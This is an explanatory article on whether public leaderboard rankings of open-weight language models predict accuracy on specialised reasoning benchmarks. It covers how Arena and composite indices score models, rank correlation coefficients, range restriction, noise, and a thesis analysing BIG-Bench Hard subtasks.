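# Do leaderboard rankings of open-weight language models predict performance on specialised reasoning benchmarks?

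## What are leaderboards, open-weight models and specialised reasoning benchmarks?

A language model is a computer program that has learned to predict the next word by training on a very large body of text, and can use this skill to answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by one overall score. The organisation that runs it calculates this score from several benchmarks or from a large number of votes.

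Readers often take a high leaderboard rank as a sign that a model is good in general, including at tasks the leaderboard doesn't cover. One way to check this is to rank a group of models by the leaderboard and again by accuracy on a specialised reasoning benchmark, then see how similar the two rankings are. A specialised reasoning benchmark tests one kind of reasoning, such as deduction, moral reasoning or keeping track of where objects are. The result will depend a good deal on which leaderboard is used, because leaderboards rank models in three quite different ways.

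### Averages of benchmark scores

The simplest way to rank models is to run them all on the same few benchmarks and average each model's scores. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for download, began doing this in 2023 with its Open LLM Leaderboard. Its researchers had found it nearly impossible to reproduce the scores in papers and marketing releases, because developers published numbers without code and often picked prompts that suited their own model. By mid-2024 the original tests had become too easy for the models, and some contained errors. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* introduced a second version with six new benchmarks.

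| Benchmark | What a model has to do |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer multiple-choice questions from 14 academic subjects, with ten options each |
| GPQA | Answer PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that lay people find hard |
| IFEval | Follow instructions that a program can check, such as including a keyword or using a given format; the content of the answer does not count |
| BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) | Complete 23 varied tasks, from logical formulas to detecting sarcasm, on which earlier models had not beaten the average human |
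| MATH, level 5 | Solve the hardest problems from a collection of high-school mathematics competitions |
| MuSR | Read a story of about 1,000 words and solve a murder mystery, work out where objects are or assign people to teams |

A plain mean of six percentages would be misleading, because guessing earns different amounts on different tests. Someone who picks at random gets about 10% on MMLU-Pro and 50% on a test with two options. Hugging Face therefore rescaled each score before averaging:

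rescaled score = 100 × (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

Rescaling turns a raw 55 on MMLU-Pro into 50, but a raw 55 on a two-option test into only 10. This can reverse a ranking. In Hugging Face's own example, model A scores 0 on a test with open answers and 52 on a two-option test, while model B scores 10 and 40. On raw averages, A leads by 26 to 25. After rescaling, A's 52 becomes 4 and B's 40, which is below chance, becomes 0, so B leads by 5 to 2. The ranking therefore depends partly on how the average is calculated, and a reasonable person could have chosen a different method, such as giving mathematics double weight.

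The six tests also generally do not penalise guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out in its survey of popular leaderboards that MATH and MuSR give credit only for right answers and none for "I don't know", and that the same generally holds for MMLU-Pro, GPQA and IFEval. On BBH a model cannot decline to answer, because the software records the option to which the model assigns the highest probability.

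Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, counted 4,576 models on version 2 of the leaderboard when it stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025. They represent 64 architectures and range from below 1 billion to above 140 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, whose count is the usual measure of a model's size. According to Kearns, the creators said they closed the leaderboard because it had become obsolete. Models had improved at reasoning and at agentic work, which involves using tools to carry out tasks of many steps, and the six benchmarks did not assess these abilities. Over both versions, the leaderboard evaluated more than 11,000 models, by Hugging Face's count. Kearns considered it almost certainly the largest public database of its kind, which is why so much of the research on agreement between benchmarks uses it.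 Its results cover only models released up to early 2025, and the field has changed considerably since then.

### Votes

Chatbot Arena, which researchers at Berkeley started in 2023, scores models by visitors' votes instead of an answer key. A visitor types any prompt, sees replies from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for the better one. The project later became LMArena and, according to the guide site Local AI Master, has been called Arena since 28 January 2026. All three names are still in use.

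To turn votes into ratings, Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that Arena's *FAQ* likens to the Elo system in chess. Each model gets an unknown strength θ, and the chance that voters prefer B to A depends only on the difference between the two strengths:

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_B − θ_A))

Arena then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes together. Two models that were never paired can still be compared through shared opponents. Arena normally multiplies the strengths by 400 and adds 1,000, which makes them look like chess ratings but doesn't change the predictions.

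The fit can also correct for some of the voters' biases. One extension adjusts for the style of a reply. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 the company added two more corrections for votes that users cast in the middle of a chat. These voters favoured the reply on the left and models from the same organisation that had produced the earlier replies.

On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with a rating of 1,527, 7 points ahead of the next model. Under the rating formula, a 7-point lead means voters would choose the leader only slightly more than half the time, so a difference of one place near the top means very little. Arena lists a model once it has at least 1,000 votes, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. The same rules let developers test several unreleased variants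 first, so they can tune for the ranking.

Arena presents this table as showing which model is best at everyday chat, which is quite different from solving logic puzzles. A voter who cannot solve the puzzle in the prompt may well prefer the reply that sounds more confident, and Arena has no official solution with which to correct the vote.

### Composite indices

A third group of leaderboards combines many benchmarks into an index and replaces the benchmarks as models outgrow them. The firm Artificial Analysis publishes the Intelligence Index, which is still a weighted average, though of a very different set of tests from Hugging Face's six. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index contains nine evaluations in four categories, each worth 25%:

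- Knowledge work: AA-Briefcase (15%), in which a model works through simulated business projects with thousands of source files; AutomationBench-AA (5%), on office software; and GDP.pdf (5%), on long professional documents.
- Coding: FrontierCode 2.0 (15%), on changes to real software projects, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%), on work at a command line.
- Science: Terminal-Bench-Science (15%) and CritPt (10%), a set of hard physics problems.
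- General: AA-Omniscience (15%), which tests factual knowledge and, for a third of its weight, how well a model avoids making things up; and HLE-Diamond (10%), 1,000 difficult questions of which half test reasoning and half knowledge.

Artificial Analysis is confident that no other existing metric gives a more useful overall comparison than its index, but adds that the index may not apply directly to every use. The second point matters more here, because none of the nine evaluations tests deduction alone or tests moral reasoning, and most of the index now consists of long practical tasks. If the index predicts accuracy on short puzzles, it must be because the two kinds of task have something in common.

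The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, does not require every model to take the same tests. In mid-2026 it drew on 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's description, and few models have scores on all of them. Epoch assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−a(C − D))

Here C is the model's general capability, D the difficulty of the benchmark and a the steepness of its curve. Epoch estimates all these numbers jointly from all the scores it has. It infers which of two benchmarks is harder from the results of models tested on both, rather than setting the difficulty by hand. If one model has been tested on benchmarks 1 to 4 and another on benchmarks 3 to 6, their results on 3 and 4 help put both models on the same scale. Good results on harder benchmarks raise a model's score more. A model needs results on at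 least four benchmarks to get a score. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model can score low on the index while being very good in its own field, because the index represents one broad capability. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering on the same scale. For example, a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall has the mathematics results expected of a generally stronger model.

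### Where people look at the end of 2026

When the Open LLM Leaderboard closed, burtenshaw recommended Chatbot Arena on Hugging Face's site as the first place to look, and listed several narrower leaderboards. In an angry reply, one user complained that small developers now had nowhere to compare their models with everybody else's. The complaint was partly justified, because Arena's 427 entries are mostly the main releases of companies and research groups, and no leaderboard of similar size has replaced the old one for the thousands of home-made variants.

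The three rankings described above, Arena's and the two indices, are now the obvious places to look for comparisons of open-weight models. There are no direct figures on who consults which, but signs of use are easy to find. Arena was still adding models with downloadable weights in October 2026, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Artificial Analysis's page *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 have the highest scores on a measure called the Progress Index. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka copies the firm's Intelligence Index scores into a gallery of models. Readers can filter Epoch AI's *Models* by whether the weights are open. In a version of that list covering releases up to early September 2026, closed models held the top ten places.

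### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Artificial Analysis and many others call these models "open source", although a developer can release the parameters and keep the training data private. Users of a closed model send their questions to the developer's servers instead of running the model themselves.

Open-weight models suit a study of rankings because anyone with enough computing power can run them on a new test, under the same conditions for every model, and run them again a year later. Developers can withdraw access to closed models in the meantime, and Arena has a rule for removing models whose developers do so within 30 days of launch.

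The sizes of open-weight models are also public, so a researcher can check whether two rankings agree only because both put large models first. The programmer Simon Willison noted in August 2026 that Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion parameters, roughly sixty times as many, scored one point higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna also scored 52, but Willison could only guess at its size.

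Open-weight models come in families. A developer trains several sizes by a similar recipe, and other people then fine-tune them, which means training them further for some purpose, or merge several into one. Comparing models within a family can isolate the effect of a single step. When Hugging Face launched version 2 of its leaderboard, the chat version of Meta's Llama 3 70B ranked second overall, but its rescaled score on GPQA, a benchmark of expert science questions, was 4.92, against 19.67 for the base model it was fine-tuned from. Fine-tuning seems to have lowered its GPQA score by about 15 points, which its overall rank did not reflect. Some entries went through more than twenty successive rounds of fine-tuning and merging, and many are closely related, so the 4,576 models provide far fewer than 4,576 independent pieces of evidence.

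### Specialised reasoning benchmarks

Web of Lies, one of the tasks in BBH, is a narrow test of deduction. In the first item that Kearns reproduces, Fidel tells the truth, Jerry says that Fidel tells the truth, and Vina says that Jerry does. Millicent says that Vina lies, and Raymond says that Millicent lies. The model has to work out whether Raymond tells the truth. He does, because Fidel, Jerry and Vina are all truthful, which means Millicent is lying. The item requires five correct steps of reasoning but no knowledge of the world, and a random guess would be right half the time.

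Tracking Shuffled Objects tests the ability to follow changes. For example, Alice starts with a yellow ball, Bob with a blue one and Claire with a pink one. Claire and Alice swap, then Alice and Bob, then Claire and Bob. Bob gets the pink ball from Alice, then swaps it for the yellow one, which Claire got in the first swap.

Whether the first test measures deduction and the second spatial tracking is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Kearns applies it to language models with the example of mathematics, where people care less about a model's score on a particular benchmark than about whether it can do mathematics. A model might fail Web of Lies because of the wording rather than the deduction, or pass because its training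 data contained very similar items. The same doubt applies to leaderboards, whose averages people read as measures of general ability. A weak match between a leaderboard and a specialised test may therefore mean that the two abilities differ, or that one of the two is a poor test.

A strong correlation can also mislead, because some specialised tests are part of a leaderboard's average. MuSR, a test of reasoning over stories, makes up one sixth of the Open LLM Leaderboard's score. If the six benchmarks were unrelated and their scores equally spread out, MuSR would still correlate with the average at 1/√6, or about 0.41, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. (Its covariance with the average would be a sixth of its own variance, and the average's standard deviation would be 1/√6 of MuSR's; dividing the first fraction by the second gives 1/√6.) Epoch's mathematics index has the same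 problem, since its benchmarks are a subset of those in the general index. Taking the test out of the average before comparing, or using a test that the leaderboard never contained, avoids this problem. The overlap hardly matters for Web of Lies alone, which is one of some two dozen tasks within BBH and makes up less than 1% of the leaderboard's score.

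## How is agreement between two rankings measured?

When a specialised test doesn't overlap with the leaderboard, a single correlation coefficient is used to measure how similarly the two rank the same models. Researchers mostly use Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ or Kendall's τ. All three range from −1 to 1, but they often differ by 0.1 or 0.2 on the same data, so a reported correlation of 0.7 is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

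### The three coefficients

Pearson's r uses the scores themselves. If model i scores x_i on the leaderboard and y_i on the specialised test, and x̄ and ȳ are the average scores, then

r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_i − x̄)² × Σ(y_i − ȳ)²)

Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, reaches 1 only if the scores lie on a straight line. Suppose three models score 20, 40 and 60 on a leaderboard and 30, 32 and 90 on a logic test. Both tests rank the models in the same order, but r is 0.88 because the leaderboard scores rise in equal steps while the logic scores rise by 2 points and then by 58.

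Real benchmark scores may well behave like this if accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, as Epoch AI assumes in its index. Kearns preferred ranks to raw scores partly for that reason, and partly because the aim was only to see whether the same models do better on every task.

Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r calculated on ranks instead of scores. If no two models tie, the formula simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd_i² / (n(n² − 1))

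where n is the number of models and d_i is the difference between model i's two ranks. Squaring the differences makes large moves expensive: one model that moves four places lowers ρ as much as sixteen models that move one place each.

Kendall's τ looks at pairs of models. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n models. Let P be the number of pairs that both tests put in the same order and Q the number that they put in opposite orders. Then

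τ = (P − Q) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Of the three, τ is the easiest to put into words. Without ties, every pair belongs to either P or Q, so the bottom of the fraction equals P + Q, and

(1 + τ)/2 = P / (P + Q)

The right-hand side is the probability that both tests rank two randomly chosen models in the same order. A τ of 0 means the tests agree on 50% of pairs, as expected by chance. A τ of 0.5 means they agree on 75%, and a τ of 0.8 means they agree on 90%.

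Ties complicate this, and they are common when a test has few questions. A tied pair counts neither for nor against agreement, so the formula above, which statisticians call τ-a, cannot reach 1. A variant called τ-b corrects for this by removing tied pairs from the denominator:

τ-b = (P − Q) / √((N − N₁)(N − N₂))

Here N is the total number of pairs, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in the first and second rankings. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses τ-b throughout because its rankings contain many ties. With ties, (1 + τ)/2 only roughly estimates how often two tests agree.

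If the scores on both tests follow a normal distribution, theory also links τ to Pearson's r:

τ = (2/π) arcsin r

A Pearson's r of 0.70 corresponds to a Kendall's τ of 0.49, or agreement on about 75% of pairs, whereas a τ of 0.70 means agreement on 85%. A reader who treats the two measures as equal will overestimate the agreement in a study that reports Pearson's r.

### An example with eight models

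Suppose a leaderboard ranks eight models from A to H, and a specialised test then ranks them as follows.

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Rank on the specialised test | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Squared difference | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Eight models make 28 pairs. The two rankings disagree on four of them: A and B, A and C, E and F, and G and H. They agree on the other 24, so Kendall's τ = (24 − 4)/28 = 0.71. The squared differences in rank add up to 10, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 60/504 = 0.88. Either value would count as strong agreement. If two of these models were picked at random, the one ranked higher on the leaderboard would also rank higher on the benchmark 86% of the time.

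Most people want the best model, though, and the leaderboard's top model comes only third on the specialised test. Among A, B and C, the two rankings agree on one pair and disagree on two, so τ = (1 − 2)/3 = −0.33. Three models are far too few to conclude that the rankings run in opposite directions at the top, but the overall τ of 0.71 does not guarantee that the same model comes first in both.

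Counting how many top models the two lists share is also useful. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), which looks for benchmarks that predict how well a model will learn to grade other models' answers, calls this coverage at top-k. In the example, the lists have different first-place models but share one of their top two and all of their top three. Someone with time to try three models on their own task would have found the best one by trying the leaderboard's top three, even though τ among those three is negative.

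### Range restriction

The same example shows why correlations depend so much on which models a study includes. If the eight models are split into a stronger half, A to D, and a weaker half, E to H, the two rankings agree on all sixteen pairs that have one model from each half. Within each half, they agree on only four of the six pairs, which gives a τ of 0.33. The overall τ of 0.71 is therefore high largely because it includes comparisons between strong and weak models, which almost any reasonable test would rank correctly.

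Range restriction is the fall in correlation that results from comparing only models of similar strength. Its size is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose scores on the specialised test rise in a straight line with leaderboard scores, with the same amount of scatter around the line everywhere. A researcher then drops models until the standard deviation of the leaderboard scores is u times what it was. The correlation changes from r to

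r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

If r was 0.90 and the spread shrinks to a third, r′ is 0.57. The line and the scatter around it are the same as before, but the scatter is now large compared with the differences between the models.

Upadhyay and colleagues reported a τ of 0.89 between two rankings of 75 search systems, one based on human judgements of relevance and the other on a language model's. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) repeated the analysis without the 15 weakest systems, and τ fell to 0.84. By the formula for pairs, a τ of 0.84 means that the two methods disagree on about 8% of pairs, which is also the figure the paper gives. The fall is modest because the remaining 60 systems still cover a wide range. A comparison of only the five best systems could easily have produced a much larger fall.

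Scores on the specialised test can also be close together. In the reward-modelling study, all the models scored between 90 and 95% on the chat category, which had relatively low correlations with other benchmarks. The study attributes these low correlations to the difficulty of telling the models apart.

Both the lower and the higher correlation can be correct, but they are useful for different decisions. Someone choosing between a model with 1 billion parameters and one with 70 billion can rely on the correlation for the full range of models. Someone choosing between the two best models that fit on a particular graphics card needs the correlation for models of about that strength, which studies report much less often.

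### Too few models

Running a large model on a new test costs money, so many studies compare ten models or fewer. A correlation from so few models is very uncertain. The usual way to express this is Fisher's interval, which first converts r to a scale on which its errors are roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

On this scale the standard error is 1/√(n − 3). A 95% interval therefore runs from z − 1.96/√(n − 3) to z + 1.96/√(n − 3), and the function tanh converts both ends back into correlations. For an observed correlation of 0.70, the results are:

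| Number of models | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.48 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.13 to 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.37 to 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.52 to 0.82 |
| 200 | 0.62 to 0.76 |

With ten models, the data are consistent with both an almost useless leaderboard and an excellent one. The method works best for Pearson's r, and the interval it gives for ρ is slightly too narrow. For the example's ρ of 0.88, the interval is 0.46 to 0.98.

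A random ordering of eight models would reach a τ of 0.71 or higher about 0.7% of the time, because only 285 of the 40,320 possible orders disagree with the leaderboard on four pairs or fewer. The leaderboard in the example is therefore almost certainly related to the specialised test, but eight models are too few to show whether the relation is moderate or very strong.

Five models are too few to support even the first conclusion. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a study of conversations in European languages, reports a τ of 0.60 between its own ranking of five models and the Arena's. It rightly describes such values as descriptive rather than significant. A random order of five models reaches 0.60 or more about 12% of the time.

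These calculations treat each model as independent evidence, so the table understates the uncertainty when several models share a base model.

### Noisy scores

A model's benchmark score also depends partly on luck, because a different set of similar questions would have given a different score. For a model that can answer 70% of such questions, the standard error on a test of 100 questions is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 4.6 percentage points. Two models that differ by 3 points could easily rank in the opposite order on another 100 questions.

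Statisticians describe the problem with a test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models. Noise in either test pulls the correlation towards zero, an effect known as attenuation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.90 and the leaderboard has no noise. If the models' real accuracies on the 100-question test have a standard deviation of 15 points, the test's reliability is 15²/(15² + 4.6²), or 0.91, and the observed correlation should be about 0.86. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, reliability drops to 0.54 and the observed correlation to 0.66. A narrow range of models therefore reduces the observed correlation both by lowering the true correlation, which this calculation held fixed, and by making the same amount of noise larger relative to the real differences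 between models.

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities estimates the true correlation. This correction is exact for Pearson's r if the errors in the two tests are independent, but only approximate for rank correlations. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies it using split-half reliability. For a benchmark, this would mean dividing the questions randomly into two halves, scoring every model on both and correlating the two sets of scores. Each half is noisier than the full test because it has fewer questions, so the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the full test's reliability as 2h/(1 + h), where h is the correlation between the halves. Halves that correlate at 0.60 imply a reliability of 0.75.

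The correction can also fail badly, because reliability is itself an estimate. *Measured or Real?* (2026) used only two training runs to correct the correlation between two measures of how a neural network handles its training images. For 70 of 100 image classes, the corrected value fell outside the possible range of −1 to 1. The same paper found that the correction helps when there is enough data. In a simulation with 500 units, it cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. Studies of eight or ten models are much closer to the first case, so a corrected correlation from so few models warrants caution unless the study also reports the uncorrected one.

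A more cautious approach is to report the correlation unadjusted, with an estimate of the highest value it could have reached. *BenchBrowser* (2026) made this estimate for eight open-weight models. It drew random samples of a benchmark's questions, ranked the models on each sample, and calculated τ between that ranking and the one from the full benchmark. If the ranking from a small sample agrees with the full benchmark's ranking at a τ of only 0.8, then a τ of 0.7 for another test of that size is about as high as could be expected.

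### The 2024 study of benchmark agreement

*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz et al., 2024) is the most systematic study of these choices. Developers of a new benchmark often validate it by showing that it ranks models much as an established benchmark does. Perlitz and colleagues call this benchmark agreement testing, and noticed that developers did it in different ways. They collected results for more than 200 models on over 40 benchmarks and varied one choice at a time.

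The choice of reference made a large difference. The Open LLM Leaderboard had a τ of 0.69 with BIG-Bench Hard but only 0.36 with Chatbot Arena. This means it ordered about 85% of model pairs the same way as BIG-Bench Hard, and about 68% the same way as the Arena's voters. Both τ values must come from open-weight models, since the leaderboard tested no others. They also concern its first version, which did not yet include BIG-Bench Hard, so overlap did not inflate the 0.69. Part of the gap could still come from the choice of models, because the leaderboard may have different models in common with the Arena than with BIG-Bench Hard.

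Benchmarks also agreed less on models adjacent in the ranking than on models drawn at random from all of it, as expected from range restriction. When Perlitz and colleagues split the models into tiers, the average τ was just under 0.5 among the weakest models, below 0.2 in the middle and around 0.3 at the top. The weakest models had the most widely spread scores, which probably explains part of their higher agreement. It doesn't explain why agreement was lower in the middle than at the top, and Perlitz and colleagues draw no strong conclusion from the pattern.

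The study found that Pearson's r was roughly 0.86τ + 0.21, so the gap between the two is about 0.2 when τ is near zero and about 0.1 when τ is 0.7. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025) likewise found that Pearson mostly gave the same pattern as τ-b, but with values larger in magnitude, whether positive or negative. The choice of coefficient can therefore change the result when a fixed cut-off is used. By the fitted formula, two benchmarks with a τ of 0.60 have an r of about 0.73, so they pass a threshold of 0.7 on r but fail it on τ.

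Perlitz and colleagues recommend comparing a benchmark with an aggregate of several others instead of a single one, using many randomly sampled models, and reporting agreement for groups of closely ranked models as well as for the full range. They also recommend judging a correlation by how well other benchmarks agree with the same reference, instead of by a fixed cut-off. Following this advice reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10. A standard deviation of 0.31 is very large, given that researchers argue over the difference between 0.5 and 0.7, and it suggests that many published agreement figures would have been quite different with another reasonable set of models and references.

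The first recommendation suits validating a new benchmark better than studying a leaderboard. Someone validating a benchmark wants a stable reference, and averaging several benchmarks provides one. Someone who wants to know whether the Arena predicts accuracy on logic puzzles needs the Arena's own correlation, including its peculiarities, because those are part of what its readers rely on. The advice about models applies equally to both purposes.

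IBM hosts the study's software, a package called BenchBench, with an app that runs the comparisons. Social Foundations of Computation (2024), a group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has an unrelated package of the same name for studying how stable a ranking is when it combines many tasks. The group reports that the more diverse the tasks, the more the ranking shifts after changes that should not matter, such as adding weak models.

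The 2025 version of the study returned to its original title, *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*. Its shorter abstract still refers to over 40 benchmarks and now gives Spearman's correlation as its example of a metric. The abstract reports no new findings, so the figures above still date from September 2024 and cover only models that existed by then.

Fixed cut-offs are still used despite the criticism. In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the quality of 15 benchmarks partly by each one's average τ with others in the same field, and counted values above 0.7 as high. Thirteen of the 15 reached at least 0.70. But the 11 models were all open-weight and ranged from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, so size alone could explain much of the agreement. The lowest average, 0.52, was for AIME 2024, a mathematics contest with 30 questions. With so few questions, the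 score of a model that can solve half of such problems has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so noise alone could explain much of the shortfall.

τ can be high even when results on individual questions are odd, because it compares only total scores. Qian and colleagues also checked how often a larger model failed a question that a smaller one from the same family answered correctly. Their formula implies that this happened in roughly 12% of comparisons on SIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, against about 1% on the science questions of ARC. SIQA's average τ with its peers was still 0.73. Perlitz and colleagues warn against treating high agreement as proof that two benchmarks measure the same thing, because strong models tend to be strong at many tasks, so tests of quite different abilities can rank them alike.

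## What do the thousands of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard show?

The Open LLM Leaderboard has several thousand entries, all open-weight, and Hugging Face asked each one the same questions in the same order. It therefore avoids the problems of a ten-model sample, which is too small to tell a useful leaderboard from a useless one, and of a mixed sample, which can hide differences between open-weight and closed models.

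In an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns split the leaderboard's results on one of its six benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), into separate tasks and compared how models rank on each. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed models' answers to individual questions on all six.

### Nineteen reasoning tasks

The leaderboard shows only one BBH score per model, so Kearns went back to the raw results and calculated accuracy on each subtask. Kearns dropped four of the 23 subtasks because they had results for only some of the models, which left 19. A further 181 models had incomplete results. Kearns found no sign that they differed from the rest in size, date or performance, and dropped them, leaving 4,395 models. Most of the subtasks have 250 questions, with between 2 and 19 answer options. The subtasks cover logic, counting, sarcasm, the order of adjectives and film recommendations.

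Kearns calculated Spearman's ρ for each of the 171 pairs of the nineteen subtasks. The average was 0.64. The highest, 0.93, was between Penguins in a Table and Reasoning about Colored Objects. In the first, a model reads the ages, heights and weights of some penguins and answers questions such as how many are under eight years old. In the second, it reads a list of objects with their colours and gives the colour of one of them. Both tasks involve looking something up in a short list, so it is not surprising that models rank almost identically on them.

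The lowest ρ was 0.11, between Web of Lies, the puzzle about who is telling the truth, and Sports Understanding, which asks whether a sentence such as "Bam Adebayo scored a reverse layup in the Western Conference Finals" is plausible. Sports Understanding depends on knowing about athletes and competitions, while Web of Lies requires no knowledge of the world.

If scores are roughly normal, a ρ of 0.64 means that about 73% of model pairs are in the same order on two subtasks. The figure is 89% for the penguins and coloured objects subtasks, and 54% for the sports and lies subtasks, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

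These figures compare one narrow test with another. A leaderboard has an easier job, because averaging many tests cancels out some of the noise and peculiarities of each. If every pair of subtasks had the same correlation r, the correlation between one subtask and the average of m others would be

R = r√m / √(1 + (m − 1)r)

With r = 0.64 and m = 18, R is 0.79, or agreement on about 80% of pairs. This estimate is rough because it treats ρ as Pearson's r and the real correlations vary widely. It suggests that a leaderboard of 18 BBH subtasks would predict a typical nineteenth quite well, but would be less accurate for a subtask that correlates unusually weakly with the others.

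### Removing model size

Part of this agreement comes from size alone, because larger models do better on most tasks. To find out how much agreement remains without size, Kearns first fitted an S-shaped curve to each subtask:

expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−α(ln n − β))

Here n is the number of parameters and c is the score from guessing, such as 0.2 with five options. Each subtask has its own α, which sets how steeply scores rise with size, and its own β, the value of ln n at which a model scores halfway between guessing and full marks.

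The curve relating model size to score fitted some subtasks much better than others. It explained 52% of the variance in scores on Ruin Names, in which a model has to pick the funny misspelling of a film or band name, such as "whitesnape" for Whitesnake. It explained only 12% on Web of Lies, in which a model has to work out who is lying.

Kearns then subtracted each model's expected score from its actual score and correlated the ranks of these differences, called residuals. Suppose the curve predicts 50% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 80% for one with 70 billion. If the small model scores 60% and the large one 75%, their residuals are +10 and −5, so the small model now ranks higher. The new ranking shows which models perform well for their size.

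On the residuals, the average ρ fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs of subtasks became slightly negative. Most of the agreement therefore remained. A simpler calculation gives a similar result. If size explains a share s of the variance in each of two tests, and scores rise in a straight line with log size, the correlation that remains is

r′ = (r − s) / (1 − s)

With r = 0.64 and s = 0.3, r′ is 0.49. The formula also shows that model size alone cannot account for the correlation of 0.64. Size would have to explain 64% of the variance in both tests, and even on Ruin Names it explained only 52%.

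The figure of 0.48 is more relevant to somebody whose graphics card limits them to models of about one size. Using that figure in the earlier formula for an average of 18 subtasks gives 0.67. The average would still be a useful guide, but it would put only about 74% of pairs in the right order.

The remaining 0.48 can't be attributed to reasoning ability alone, because correcting for parameter count doesn't remove other differences between models that could affect many subtasks at once. Two models with 7 billion parameters can differ greatly in how much text they were trained on, how good that text was and when they were trained.

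### Capabilities that grow at different rates

Kearns next tried to identify the abilities behind the 19 scores. The structured capabilities model, the thesis's main contribution, assumes that a few hidden capabilities produce the scores and that each capability grows with model size at its own rate. For one language model and subtask i, it can be written as

transformed scoreᵢ = Σₖ Lᵢₖ(wₖ ln n + εₖ) + eᵢ

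The transformation undoes the S-curve, so a straight line can describe the effect of size. Inside the brackets, wₖ ln n is the level of capability k predicted from the model's size, and εₖ is how far the model is above or below that level. The weight Lᵢₖ is how much subtask i depends on capability k. The last term, eᵢ, covers anything specific to the subtask, such as confusing wording or luck in which questions were chosen.

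Kearns used five capabilities, a number chosen by comparing the data with random data of the same size. Three of them accounted for 91% of the variation that the subtasks share:

- The first (41%) appears already in small models and matters most for counting, simple formulas and looking things up in a list.
- The second (36%) arrives at larger sizes. It matters most for sarcasm, humour and everyday judgements about causes, and to a moderate degree for logical deduction.
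- The third (14%) appears mostly in the largest models. It matters most for Temporal Sequences, which asks when somebody was free during a day, and for Tracking Shuffled Objects.

This may help explain why an average can mislead about a particular kind of reasoning. Few of the 19 subtasks depend heavily on the third capability, following a situation through several changes, so a model that is weak at it could still have a good BBH score.

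Kearns also addresses whether a single general ability explains most scores. An ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores had produced one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variation. Kearns considers this factor a stand-in for model size because it broke up in the structured model, but the thesis's own results make this doubtful. When Kearns transformed the scores but left size out, the three main factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly as they did with size included. The dominant factor therefore seems to have broken up because of the transformation, not because size was added.

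### Predicting a subtask from the others

A stricter test is whether results on some reasoning tasks predict scores on a task that played no part in the fit. Kearns ran it 19 times, leaving out a different subtask each time:

1. Estimate every model's capabilities from the other 18 subtasks.
2. Take the 80% of models with the lowest scores on the missing subtask, and use them to estimate how much it depends on each capability.
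3. Predict the scores of the top 20%, and calculate the mean squared error.

This resembles using this year's models to predict how next year's stronger models will perform. Kearns compared the structured model with two baselines. One used only the number of parameters, and the other used principal components, which are weighted sums of the 18 scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the scores' variation as possible.

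| Subtask left out | Error from size only | Error from principal components | Error from structured model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins in a Table | 1.112 | 0.094 | 0.082 |
| Logical Deduction | 1.326 | 0.103 | 0.096 |
| Reasoning about Colored Objects | 1.682 | 0.096 | 0.146 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | 3.310 | 1.278 | 1.205 |
| Sports Understanding | 2.041 | 1.379 | 1.612 |
| Web of Lies | 7.084 | 5.500 | 4.835 |
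| Temporal Sequences | 25.289 | 10.087 | 5.879 |
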